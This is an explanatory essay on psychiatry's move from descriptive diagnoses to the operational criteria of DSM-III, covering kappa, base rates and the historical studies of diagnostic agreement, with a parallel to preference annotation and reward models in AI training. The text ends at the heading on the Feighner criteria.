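# Reliability versus validity in psychiatry's shift to operational diagnostic criteria, and what it implies for AI preference annotation

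## What do reliability and validity mean, and how is agreement measured?

Almost no psychiatric diagnosis can be confirmed by a laboratory test, so psychiatrists diagnose most mental disorders from what patients say and how they behave. It is much easier to count how often two clinicians give the same patient the same diagnosis than to find out whether that diagnosis is true. Psychiatrists have argued for half a century about how much agreement is worth when the truth of the diagnosis is unknown.

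Doctors now use blood and imaging tests to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease, according to KFF Health News' *Psychiatrists’ Use of Biomarkers Could Open a New Window*. But the American Psychiatric Association said in January 2026 that biomarkers (biological signs of an illness that a test can pick up) were not ready for widespread use in psychiatry. For nearly all other diagnoses, clinicians use a manual, either the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) or the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). Psychiatrists, psychologists, other physicians, researchers and insurance companies all use the DSM, according to WBHM's *It’s the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*.

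In 1980 the third edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, DSM-III, replaced loose descriptions of disorders with explicit checklists, mainly so that clinicians would agree on diagnoses. Critics have since argued that psychiatrists gained this agreement by giving up some accuracy. AI companies now do something that looks similar. They pay people to judge which of two answers from a model is better, usually with no test that could settle the matter, and they write detailed rulebooks so that the judges agree. Whether psychiatry's experience is a warning to these companies depends on two easily confused properties of a measure, reliability and validity.

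### Consistent and correct

Reliability is how consistently a procedure gives the same result. With a reliable diagnostic procedure, two clinicians who see the same patient usually reach the same diagnosis, and a patient whose condition has not changed usually gets the same diagnosis a week later. Validity is how well a label or measure captures what its users want it to capture, which psychologists call the construct. Schizophrenia and writing ability are both constructs.

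Suppose two examiners grade essays by counting the words. They would agree on every essay, and would give the same marks if they counted again in a month. Their grading is almost perfectly reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of quality, because a long essay can be bad. The examiners' agreement wouldn't reveal this problem, because comparing raters only exposes mistakes that they don't all make.

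Finding that kind of mistake requires checking validity directly. Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025) describe the usual ways to do this in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*. Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers all aspects of the construct. Word counts lack it because they leave out whether the essay has an argument. Researchers mostly judge content validity by asking experts and members of the target population to review the items. *Reliability and Validity Issues Related to Interactive Tailored Patient Assessments* acknowledges that there is no rigorous way to assess it.

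Criterion validity is how strongly a measure is related to some outside standard. For the essays, the standard might be the marks given by a panel of experienced teachers. When the standard is a later outcome, this is called predictive validity. A common example is a college admission test that forecasts later grades. A diagnosis has predictive validity if it forecasts how the illness will progress or which drug will help.

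All this presupposes an outside standard, which psychiatry often lacks. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) asked doctors in 19 countries to diagnose patients from written case descriptions, to find out how often the doctors agreed and how often they were right. For most cases, the best available answer key was a diagnosis that a few senior psychiatrists had settled by consensus and other senior psychiatrists had reviewed. The researchers described this as a point of comparison, not a definitive truth. "Accuracy" in their study therefore means agreement with a more expert group. That is reasonable to measure, but any misconception the experts share will also be in the answer key.

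Researchers turn to construct validity when no single standard is adequate for judging a measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in the 1950s. Rodríguez Puente (2026) recounts in *The DSM validation method and its decision points* that it was meant for attributes nobody had defined operationally. The researcher starts from a theory of the construct, derives what a good measure of it should and should not correlate with, and tests these predictions. A new anxiety scale should correlate with established anxiety scales (convergent validity) but not much with an intelligence test (discriminant validity). If it correlates strongly with the intelligence test, there is a problem with either the scale or the theory. Psychiatrists check a diagnosis in a similar way against validators, which are evidence from outside the symptom list, such as family history or the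 later course of the illness.

Psychologists and psychiatrists use "validity" somewhat differently. Rodríguez Puente notes that people commonly call a psychiatric diagnosis valid if the category corresponds to a real disorder, though this notion has no widely accepted definition. This is a stricter requirement than predicting something useful, because a category could help a doctor choose a treatment and still group together several unrelated illnesses. Rodríguez Puente calls the practical value of a diagnosis its utility and treats it separately from validity. Psychometricians would object to calling a test itself valid or invalid. *How do I develop a psychological test or questionnaire?* applies the term only to the conclusions that someone draws from the scores. For example, a word count can support conclusions about how much paper to buy, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about writing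 ability.

### Kappa

Raw percentage agreement can mislead badly because it can be high even when the diagnoses are worthless. Suppose two clinicians ignore their patients and each say "no disorder" at random 95% of the time. They will agree on about 90% of patients (0.95 × 0.95 for both saying no, plus 0.05 × 0.05 for both saying yes).

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. The formula is

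kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed proportion of agreement and Pe is the proportion that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater says yes. The numerator is the agreement that the raters achieved beyond chance. The denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and raters who agree less often than chance get a negative number.

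For example, suppose two clinicians each decide whether 100 patients at a mood clinic have depression. Both say yes to 20 patients and both say no to 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each clinician alone saying yes to 10. Observed agreement is 80%. Each clinician said yes to 30 patients and no to 70, so by chance they would both say yes to 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and both say no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), which makes the agreement expected by chance (Pe) 58%. Kappa is therefore 0.22 / 0.42, or 0.52, meaning that the clinicians achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

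If the same two clinicians worked in a general practice, where fewer patients are depressed, they might again see 100 people and disagree on 20, with each clinician alone saying yes to 10. But this time they both say yes to only 5 and both say no to 75.

| | Mood clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 20 | 5 |
| Both say no | 60 | 75 |
| Only one says yes | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement (Po) | 80% | 80% |
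| Chance agreement (Pe) | 58% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The percentage agreement is the same, but kappa has fallen by more than half because of the base rate, the share of cases in a sample that have the condition. When almost no one has the condition, two raters can agree on most people by chance, and kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Some treat it as a defect, but kappa arguably reflects a real difference between the two settings. In the mood clinic, when one clinician says yes, the other also says yes in 20 of 30 cases. In the general practice, that happens in 5 of 15 cases, so a patient there who is told they have depression has only a one-in-three chance that the second clinician would confirm it. The 80% agreement figure doesn't show this. When both clinicians say yes equally often, as in these tables, kappa equals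 the chance that the second says yes after the first says yes, minus the chance that the second says yes after the first says no. That is 67% minus 14% in the mood clinic, and 33% minus 12% in the general practice.

Comparing kappas across samples can mislead, because kappa depends partly on how common the disorder is. Suppose the true diagnoses were known, and each clinician independently detected 80% of true cases and wrongly labelled 10% of everyone else. Where 30% of patients have the disorder, two such clinicians would agree 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. Where 5% have it, they would agree 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. A reader who saw only the kappas would conclude that the diagnosis or the clinicians had got much worse, even though the clinicians were equally skilled in both samples.

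Mild imbalance lowers kappa only slightly. In *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a note from the University at Buffalo, two observers who agree 90% of the time have a kappa of 0.80 when joint yeses and joint noes are equal in number, and 0.76 when one outnumbers the other by 2.6 to 1. Rare diagnoses lower kappa more, and a study has to be large to estimate it for them. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I*, which describes how the American Psychiatric Association tested the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual before publication, a diagnosis that 5% of patients have would require a random sample of 560 people to bring the standard error below 0.1 (roughly, to estimate kappa to within 0.2 either way). No single clinic could supply that many in the time available, so the planners oversampled patients with the target diagnoses and weighted the results to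 correct for it.

Basic kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort every case into categories. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. Boberg and colleagues needed it because each of their doctors saw at most two of the nine cases. The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores, such as severity ratings, and gives the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients.

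The adjectives researchers attach to these numbers are conventions. The mood clinic's kappa of 0.52 counts as "moderate" on the scale of the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, uses this scale but calls it arbitrary. The team behind the DSM-5 field trials would have called the same kappa "good". Boberg and colleagues point out that in the 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss accepted only values above 0.7 as satisfactory. The same word can also cover different ranges for different coefficients. In *Bifactor exploratory structural equation modeling*, "moderate" covers 0.41 to 0.60 for kappa and 0.50 to 0.75 for the intraclass correlation.

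### One interview or two

A kappa also depends on how the researchers arranged for two clinicians to judge one patient. In a joint-rating design the clinicians rate the same interview, either sitting in the room together or watching a recording. In a test-retest design they interview the patient separately, on different occasions, and neither knows what the other concluded. (Elsewhere in psychology "test-retest" often means one questionnaire that a person fills in twice. In psychiatric reliability studies it usually involves a change of clinician.)

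Clinicians who rate the same interview have heard the same answers, so if they disagree, they must have interpreted or weighed those answers differently. One may count "I've been a bit low since the spring" as a symptom while the other does not. If each clinician conducts a separate interview, they may also ask different questions, and the patient may mention voices on Tuesday but not on Friday. Psychiatric News' *DSM Developers Employ Strategies to Strengthen Diagnostic Reliability* reports that Helena Kraemer, a consultant to the group that revised the manual, said that some of the noise in a diagnosis comes from clinicians and some from patients, and that a shared interview removes the patients' part. Joint ratings therefore tend to make a diagnosis look more reliable than it is in practice. The ratings may also not be independent, since an observer who hears the interviewer drop a line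 of questioning can guess what the interviewer has decided.

In a test-retest study, two clinicians can disagree and both be right if the patient gets better or worse between the interviews. The DSM-5 planners set the gap at between four hours and two weeks. They judged this long enough for the second assessment to be independent of the first, and short enough that very few patients would fall ill or recover in between. Their field trials used only the test-retest design, whereas the trials for DSM-III and DSM-IV had mixed the two designs, so it is risky to compare results across editions.

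Researchers can also raise kappa without changing the criteria. They can recruit only clearly ill patients and clearly well volunteers, leaving out the ambiguous cases on which clinicians make most of their errors, or they can use expert raters. Psychiatric News lists both practices as features of earlier field trials that may have skewed the results. For the DSM-5 trials, the planners selected patients at random with few exclusions, chose clinicians regardless of special expertise in the disorders, and told them to diagnose as they usually would.

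Boberg and colleagues used written cases, which are more controlled than a joint rating. Every doctor reads the same text, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on interview technique or on what the patient chose to disclose that day. The researchers suggest that agreement under these conditions is probably an upper limit on agreement in clinics. That seems plausible, though they also note that doctors in a live interview can clear up a doubtful symptom by asking about it, which they can't do with a written case.

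None of these designs would detect the essay examiners' kind of error, because clinicians who share a mistaken rule will agree whether they judge from one interview, two interviews, or written material.

### People who rate AI answers

Some of an AI model's work can be checked with an equivalent of the laboratory test, such as a program that checks a sum or whether a piece of code runs. But people also want answers that are helpful, tactful or clear, and no program can check those qualities in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the standard technique to this difficulty. Developers use human judgments to train models on problems that are hard to specify, because people often cannot put their preferences into words.

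The judgments come from preference annotation, in which an annotator sees a question and two answers from a model and chooses the better one. In some versions, annotators score each answer instead. Collecting enough good judgments is slow and expensive, so developers use the ones they have to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would favour. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes it as a proxy for human judges. The first model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

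The step from choices to scores usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

When the scores are equal, people should choose A 50% of the time. If A leads by one point, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, but the formula has no term for whether those choices were right.

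Annotators left to themselves will often disagree, so developers give them an annotation guideline, a written rulebook or rubric for judging. Like the DSM's checklists, the guideline has to settle questions that a newcomer might not think to ask. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) traced part of the disagreement between raters labelling evaluative language to guidelines that had to state whether raters should mark only explicit evaluations, only implied ones, or both.

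Developers can measure agreement between annotators with the same arithmetic that psychiatrists use, and the base rate is mostly no longer a problem. If the two answers appear in random order, each annotator picks the left-hand one about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is twice the observed agreement minus one. Annotators who agree on 75% of pairs have a kappa of 0.50. The base rate becomes a problem again when annotators must flag something rare, such as a dangerous answer among thousands of harmless ones.

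A high kappa would not solve the essay examiners' problem. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) notes, in discussing AI-assigned labels for survey text, that coders can agree consistently on the wrong thing. Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known hazards of training on human preferences. If most annotators tend to prefer the longer of two answers, or if their guideline encourages them to, they will agree more often, the reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the model trained against it will write longer answers.

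## Why did psychiatric diagnosis seem unreliable before 1980?

American psychiatrists had an official manual long before 1980, but it gave them few rules for making a diagnosis. In the 1950s the country had five official classifications of mental disorder, used in asylums, the Army, the Navy, veterans' hospitals and prisons. The American Psychiatric Association wanted a single one. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (2016) recounts that the association started from the veterans' system, sent drafts to 520 American and Canadian psychiatrists, and received 241 replies. The association published the first DSM in 1952 and DSM-II in 1968.

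DSM-I and DSM-II were thin books used mainly for administration, according to *Diagnosing the context is as important as diagnosing the individual* (2025). They described each disorder in a short paragraph, and clinicians judged which description their patient most resembled. *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders* (2003) reports that clinicians found this format easy to use. DSM-II's entry for depressive neurosis, for example, covers patients whose depression is an excessive response to a loss, to some other event they can point to, or to an "internal conflict". It doesn't specify how long the depression has to last, which other symptoms the patient needs, or how much depression is excessive. Two psychiatrists could therefore see the same widow four months after her husband's death and reach different diagnoses without either misreading the manual.

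The phrase "internal conflict" comes from psychoanalysis, whose followers dominated the drafting committee. They thought symptoms disguised conflicts the patient could not express directly, so they saw little point in sorting patients carefully by symptoms. *How “mood‐incongruent psychosis” was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III* (2025) points out that the manual gave psychiatrists almost no help in telling schizophrenia from mania. Putting causes into the descriptions probably increased disagreement, because a clinician can hear a patient describe sleeplessness but has to infer an unconscious conflict.

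DSM-II also drew finer distinctions than its predecessor. It added eight alcoholic brain syndromes and raised the number of qualifiers (words such as "acute" that clinicians attach to a diagnosis) from four to nine, according to *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (2012). Psychiatrists therefore had more distinctions to disagree about and still had no rules for applying them.

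For a long time, few psychiatrists minded that diagnosis seemed unreliable. The philosopher Miriam Solomon (2022), in *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories*, explains that diagnosis played only a small part in psychoanalysts' work. By the 1960s, few people attended the American Psychiatric Association's sessions on diagnosis, according to *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness* (2017). Biologically oriented psychiatrists cared much more. They had new drugs and electroconvulsive therapy, and they wanted diagnosis to guide the choice of treatment, as it does in the rest of medicine. Drug research also needed better diagnoses, since a trial of a treatment for schizophrenia is hard to interpret if every hospital uses the term differently.

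### How often did psychiatrists agree?

One of the most quoted figures comes from a 1949 study, published before the first DSM, in which the psychologist Philip Ash reported how often three psychiatrists at a government clinic agreed after interviewing men together. Solomon gives the result as about 20% agreement on individual diagnoses, which is how often all three psychiatrists chose the same specific diagnosis. Any two of them agreed between about 31% and 44% of the time, and all three agreed on the broad type of disorder for 46% of the men.

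Three psychiatrists will all agree less often than two will. Suppose each has a 60% chance of choosing the most popular diagnosis for a patient, and the remaining choices are so scattered that they almost never match. Two psychiatrists would then agree about 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and three about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Comparing Ash's 20% for three psychiatrists with later figures for pairs therefore doesn't show that psychiatrists improved. However, Ash's psychiatrists all heard the same interview, which made agreement easier, and even pairs of them disagreed more often than not.

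In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses: 1. A Critique of Systematic Studies* (1962), the psychiatrist Aaron Beck reviewed the existing studies and judged that methodological problems had left all of them inconclusive. He proposed systematically varying the important conditions: how experienced the psychiatrists were, how much time passed between interviews, whether they had information from other sources, and how finely the categories divided patients.

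Beck, Ward and colleagues (1962), in *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses: 2*, then designed a study to avoid artificially raising or lowering agreement. Pairs of experienced psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and diagnosed them using the standard nomenclature. The psychiatrists had met beforehand to settle what each category meant. They agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54% of the patients, which was better than comparable studies had found and far too high to be due to chance. But even under these favourable conditions, they disagreed about nearly half of the patients.

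Agreement looked much higher when the researchers measured it in other ways. When both psychiatrists said they were certain, they agreed 81% of the time. When each could name an alternative as well as a preferred diagnosis, they had at least one diagnosis in common in 82% of cases. Their ratings of how depressed the patient was, on a four-point scale, were within one point of each other 99% of the time.

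These figures suggest that the psychiatrists saw their patients more similarly than the 54% implies, but they are also easier to achieve. Patients whose diagnosis feels certain are probably the typical ones, so the 81% leaves out the hard cases. Giving each psychiatrist two choices makes an accidental match more likely. On the depression scale, two people who picked numbers from one to four at random would land within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. If both favored the two middle numbers, choosing each 40% of the time, they would do so 82% of the time. The 99% is still well above that, which suggests that psychiatrists may find it easier to agree on how severe a problem is than on what to call it.

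### Was the manual to blame?

To find out why the pairs had disagreed, the same team had the two psychiatrists discuss the patient after making their separate diagnoses. In *The Psychiatric Nomenclature*, Ward, Beck and colleagues (1962) reported the results for 40 disagreements. They attributed only 5% to the patient, who had, for example, told the two psychiatrists different things. They attributed another 32.5% to the psychiatrists, who had interviewed differently or weighed the same symptoms differently, and the remaining 62.5% to the diagnostic system.

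That last group of disagreements arose because some criteria were unclear, some distinctions were too fine to make in practice, and the system forced psychiatrists to choose one main category for patients who had features of several. If a patient is both anxious and depressed, two psychiatrists may agree about every symptom and still disagree about which problem is the main one. The manual could settle that with a rule about which diagnosis takes priority, or by allowing both, but not with clearer definitions of anxiety and depression.

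Ward's study is the most direct evidence from this period that the manual itself caused disagreement, but it is fairly weak. The sample was only forty cases, and the psychiatrists who had disagreed were the ones who judged why. They may have found it easier to fault the manual than their own interviewing. Psychiatrists' errors are also hard to separate from faults in the manual, since a psychiatrist can give a symptom too much weight only if there is a standard for the right weight. Beck and colleagues themselves recommended better training in diagnosis, a search for defects in interviewing, and more uniform clinical procedures, which are mostly changes in what clinicians do.

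### The same patients in New York and London

Beck's psychiatrists worked together and had agreed on their terms. Psychiatrists who trained in different countries had no such agreement, and hospital statistics suggested that this affected their diagnoses. American hospitals recorded much more schizophrenia than British ones, and British hospitals recorded more affective disorders (depression and mania). The gap could have come from differences between the patients or from differences in how psychiatrists diagnosed them.

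The US–UK Diagnostic Project tried to separate these explanations. Its psychiatrists interviewed patients newly admitted to hospitals in New York and London, using the same standard questions in both cities, and compared their diagnoses with the hospital staff's. In the main comparison, the New York hospitals had diagnosed schizophrenia in about 62% of their patients and the London hospitals in about 34%. The project's psychiatrists found little difference between the cities, diagnosing it in 29% of the New York patients and 35% of the London ones.

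The patients were therefore much more alike than the statistics had suggested. The difference in diagnosis also affected treatment. By about 1970 American psychiatrists could prescribe lithium for mania, but a manic patient whom a New York hospital had labelled schizophrenic might never receive it.

The close match between the London hospitals' figures and the project's does not show that the London hospitals were right, because the project's psychiatrists were not neutral judges. John Cooper, one of its leaders, began this research while training at the Maudsley Hospital in London, according to an obituary by Nixon (2025), *John Edward Cooper*. We would expect a team with British training to make diagnoses like those of British hospitals. The project showed that the two countries used "schizophrenia" differently, but it had no independent test of which use corresponded to a real illness.

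In another part of the project, Robert Kendell and colleagues (1971) filmed interviews with eight patients, five English and three American, and showed the films to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. Because both audiences watched the same interviews, differences between patients or interviewers could not explain their disagreements. The audiences differed only a little on some patients but extremely on others. One of the American patients was a young man with an unstable mood and a history of a paralysed arm that had no physical cause. About 69% of the American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia, compared with 2% of the British, most of whom thought he had a personality disorder.

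Because everyone had watched the same film, the psychiatrists must have disagreed about what the patient's behaviour meant. Kendell and colleagues concluded that the American concept of schizophrenia was much broader than the British one. It included part of what British psychiatrists called depression, and large parts of what they called mania, neurosis and personality disorder.

The responses to the film of the young man also show that most of a group can agree on a diagnosis and be wrong. Almost everyone in the British audience agreed that he did not have schizophrenia, but a sizeable majority of the Americans said that he did, so the majority in at least one audience was wrong. A study that used only one of these audiences would have missed the disagreement between them.

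*The psychiatric interview* notes that a structured interview and shared diagnostic criteria could minimise the differences between the countries, and describes the project as an important reason American researchers began to write explicit criteria.

### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

The public heard more about *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973), in which the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan reported that eight healthy people, including himself, had gained admission to 12 psychiatric hospitals by complaining of voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Rosenhan excluded a ninth participant's results because that participant had given false details about his life. Once inside, the pseudopatients behaved normally and said the voices had stopped. They stayed for an average of 19 days, and no member of staff exposed them.

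A teaching hospital then claimed that it would not make such mistakes, and Rosenhan warned its staff to expect pseudopatients over the next three months. He sent none, but 41 of the 193 new patients were confidently identified as impostors by at least one staff member.

Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who later led the work on DSM-III, published a rebuttal to Rosenhan in 1975. He borrowed an analogy from the psychiatrist Seymour Kety. If someone secretly drank a quart of blood and then vomited it in an emergency room, the doctors would diagnose a bleeding ulcer, and nobody would conclude that medicine can't diagnose ulcers. Doctors usually have to assume that patients are telling the truth. Spitzer also pointed out that the discharge notes described the pseudopatients' schizophrenia as "in remission", a phrase he found other hospitals hardly ever used. So the staff had apparently noticed that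 these patients no longer had symptoms, which Rosenhan said they had failed to do.

Even if Rosenhan's account is accurate, his pseudopatient study is poor evidence that diagnosis was unreliable. Eleven of the 12 admissions led to a diagnosis of schizophrenia and one to manic-depressive psychosis. The hospitals agreed with each other far more often than the psychiatrists in Beck's study did, but all their diagnoses were wrong. Any criticism of psychiatry that Rosenhan's study supports is therefore about the validity of diagnosis.

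Later evidence has cast serious doubt on whether Rosenhan reported the study honestly. The journalist Susannah Cahalan searched for the pseudopatients for *The Great Pretender* (2019) and could identify only two of the eight, Rosenhan and a graduate student whose memories did not match the published article. One pseudopatient's medical records list complaints that the article left out, including suicidal thoughts and sensitivity to radio signals. Those complaints would have given a psychiatrist much better reasons to admit the patient. The sociologist Andrew Scull (2023) called the study a "successful scientific fraud". The study helped turn the public against psychiatric diagnosis, but its numbers are no longer safe to rely on.

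### Spitzer and Fleiss put the studies on one scale

The earlier researchers had mostly reported percentages, with no correction for chance. Spitzer and Fleiss (1974), in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, went back to the main published studies, including Beck's and the US–UK project, and calculated kappa for them. They took one diagnosis at a time and treated it as a yes-or-no question, such as schizophrenia or anything else. These are some of their averages across studies:

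| Diagnosis | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Organic brain syndrome | 0.77 |
| Mental deficiency | 0.72 |
| Alcoholism | 0.71 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 |
| Anxiety reaction | 0.45 |
| Affective disorders | 0.41 |
| Personality disorder | 0.32 |
| Neurotic depression | 0.26 |

Only the top three diagnoses in the table passed Spitzer and Fleiss's threshold of 0.7 for satisfactory agreement. Clinicians could often support these with evidence other than a patient's account of their feelings, such as signs of brain damage, an intelligence test or a history of drinking. Agreement on schizophrenia was no better than fair, and agreement on the diagnoses below it was poor. Spitzer and Fleiss wrote that the overall reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good". Boberg and colleagues repeated this verdict in 2026 after their own study.

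The averages are less exact than they look because the original studies mixed joint and separate interviews, drew on hospitals with different mixes of patients, and used psychiatrists with different training and experience. So 0.57 is a rough summary of how psychiatrists in several places used the label "schizophrenia", and small differences between rows of the table may mean nothing. But it would be hard to explain the whole pattern this way, because the figures were low under many conditions, including some that should have made agreement easier.

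None of these studies could show how much of the problem came from the manual's lack of rules. That would have required similar clinicians to diagnose similar patients with and without explicit criteria, under otherwise identical conditions. The US–UK project came close, but its psychiatrists shared definitions, a structured interview and similar training, any of which could have improved agreement.

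Spitzer and Fleiss thought the low figures mattered because reliability limits validity. A reliable system might not be valid, they wrote, "but assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid." By validity they meant how useful a classification is for its purposes, which they listed as communication about clinical features, causes, the course of an illness, and treatment. Rodríguez Puente would call much of this utility.

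Beck's figure of 54% agreement limits how often the psychiatrists could have been right. If each patient has one correct diagnosis, at most one of two psychiatrists who disagree can be right. The psychiatrists could therefore have been right at most 77% of the time on average (all of the 54%, plus half of the other 46%). There is no lower limit, because they could have been wrong every time they agreed.

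Psychologists have a similar rule for correlations. If a measure's errors are random, its correlation with anything else cannot on average exceed the square root of its reliability. Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed in 1973 that one form of kappa is equivalent to the intraclass correlation, so the rule applies at least roughly to kappa. A kappa of 0.57 for schizophrenia would limit the diagnosis's correlation with later recovery, for example, to about 0.75. For affective disorders, a kappa of 0.41 would give a limit of about 0.64.

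These limits still allow an unreliable diagnosis to have some validity, and one that had a correlation of even 0.6 with recovery would be very useful to a doctor. But disagreement wastes some of whatever information a diagnosis could carry, so psychiatrists had a good reason to reduce it. If they had raised the kappa for schizophrenia from 0.57 to 0.90, the limit on its correlation with recovery would have risen from about 0.75 to 0.95. Whether the diagnosis then predicted recovery any better would have depended on what they had changed to get the extra agreement.

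## What are operational criteria, and how did DSM-III adopt them?

In the 1970s, Spitzer and a group of researchers in St. Louis wanted to reduce disagreement between psychiatrists by replacing the manual's descriptions with operational criteria. These are explicit rules about which symptoms a patient must have, how many, for how long, and which other conditions rule the diagnosis out.

In *You Aren't In The DSM*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab compares DSM-II's entry on anxiety neurosis with the current manual's criteria for generalized anxiety disorder. DSM-II described anxiety neurosis as anxious over-concern that extends to panic and often comes with bodily symptoms. The current criteria require excessive worry on more days than not for at least six months, three or more of six listed symptoms, and significant distress or impairment. Clinicians still have to judge whether the worry is excessive,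 but they no longer choose their own minimum duration or number of symptoms.

### Where the idea came from

The word "operational" comes from physics, where Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations we use to measure it. Length, for example, is whatever we find by laying a ruler along an object. In 1935 Stanley Stevens urged psychologists to define terms such as "sensation" through public, repeatable operations. *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* quotes a colleague who recalled that within a few years virtually everyone in psychology was some kind of operationist.

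Taken strictly, Bridgman's view would eliminate the question of validity, because if depression is defined as whatever meets the checklist, the checklist can't be wrong about depression. Most psychologists and psychiatrists who used the word "operational" wanted only a definition clear enough that different people would apply it in the same way.

The philosopher Carl Hempel recommended this milder version to psychiatrists in 1959, at a conference on field studies of mental disorder. According to *The Myth of Hempel and the DSM-III* (Cooper and Blashfield, 2018), he told them that an operational definition gives objective criteria by which any investigator can decide whether a term applies to a particular case. For example, mineral A is harder than mineral B if A scratches B. Hempel defined "operation" broadly enough to include direct observation. He said that different investigators could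 use a classification uniformly only if its categories had clear criteria that referred to publicly observable characteristics.

Hempel expected psychiatric classification to rely more and more on theory, as classifications in other sciences had, and he thought the theories could be either biological or psychodynamic. He also suggested that categories might be replaced by continuous scales. But Aubrey Lewis, a London psychiatrist in the audience, concluded that no existing theory was good enough and that a classification for international use should therefore stick to description.

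The psychiatrist Erwin Stengel, who gave the response to Hempel's talk, was reviewing the world's psychiatric classifications for the World Health Organization. His report, published the same year, also recommended operational definitions. He did not credit Hempel with the idea, and had already asked for an operational definition of "psychopathic personality" in 1958. According to the *American Handbook of Psychiatry*, Stengel thought it futile to fight over the exact definition of a type of neurosis, because given the state of knowledge at the time, such definitions were conventions, valuable for communication if psychiatrists generally accepted them. A definition used only for communication needs little more than agreement. Agreement is not enough when searching for the cause of an illness, because psychiatrists can agree on a definition that groups together patients who have different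 illnesses.

Many later writers, including Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, credited Hempel and Stengel with inspiring DSM-III. Cooper and Blashfield make a good case that Hempel's influence is a myth. None of the people who wrote the criteria on which DSM-III drew heard his talk or cited it, and two of them, Spitzer and Rodrigo Muñoz, denied that he had influenced them. Psychiatrists had also been discussing operational definitions for years before his talk. *The Role of Definitions in Psychiatry*, from the early 1950s, called for definitions with terms that trained investigators could check by feasible procedures.

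The counting rules probably came from general medicine. In the 1940s, doctors diagnosed rheumatic fever by requiring a certain combination of signs. Mandel Cohen, a Harvard psychiatrist who had worked on rheumatic heart disease, used a similar rule in a 1950 study of neurocirculatory asthenia, an anxiety condition also known as "soldier's heart". Patients qualified if they had breathing trouble and symptoms from at least two of three groups: palpitations or chest pain, nervousness or dizziness, and fatigue. Cooper and Blashfield can't prove that Cohen borrowed the format from rheumatology, but he did use it nine years before Hempel spoke. Spitzer also had experience with exact rules. In the 1960s he co-wrote a computer program that turned symptom ratings into DSM-II diagnoses.

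By the time psychiatrists called rules like Cohen's "operational," the word had lost much of Bridgman's meaning. Fatigue and guilt have no equivalent of the scratch test, so a clinician has to judge whether they are present. The rules specify how to combine those judgments, but mostly not how to make them.

### Robins and Guze's five kinds of evidence

One of Cohen's trainees, Eli Robins, moved to Washington University in St. Louis, whose psychiatry department was unusual in rejecting psychoanalysis. He and his colleague Samuel Guze wanted diagnoses that were true as well as consistent. In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970), they proposed collecting five kinds of evidence, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* sets out in more detail:

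- Clinical description covers the core symptoms, along with facts such as the patients' age and sex and what set off the illness.
- Laboratory studies include chemical tests, X-rays, post-mortem findings and psychological tests.
- Delimitation from other disorders means writing exclusion rules, so that patients with a similar but different illness don't end up in the group.
- Follow-up studies check whether patients keep the same diagnosis over the years, and whether their illnesses take a similar course and respond to the same treatment.
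- Family studies check whether the disorder is more common among the patients' relatives.

Most of this evidence comes from outside the symptom list, so it can expose a mistake that all clinicians share. Robins and Guze demonstrated the method on schizophrenia. Some patients with that diagnosis recovered well and others did not. Robins and Guze concluded from follow-up and family studies that the patients with a good prognosis had a different illness, not a milder form of schizophrenia.

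Follow-up alone would not have justified that conclusion, because the same illness can vary in severity. One patient may die of pneumonia while another with the same infection recovers in a week. Family evidence can help separate differences in severity from differences in kind. If the relatives of patients who recover tend to have mood disorders, while the relatives of those who don't tend to have schizophrenia, severity is a poor explanation for the different outcomes.

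Robins and Guze intended psychiatrists to repeat the process and use the results to revise the criteria. They acknowledged that psychiatry had little laboratory evidence, so in practice a diagnosis had to rest mainly on the other four kinds of evidence.

### The Feighner criteria

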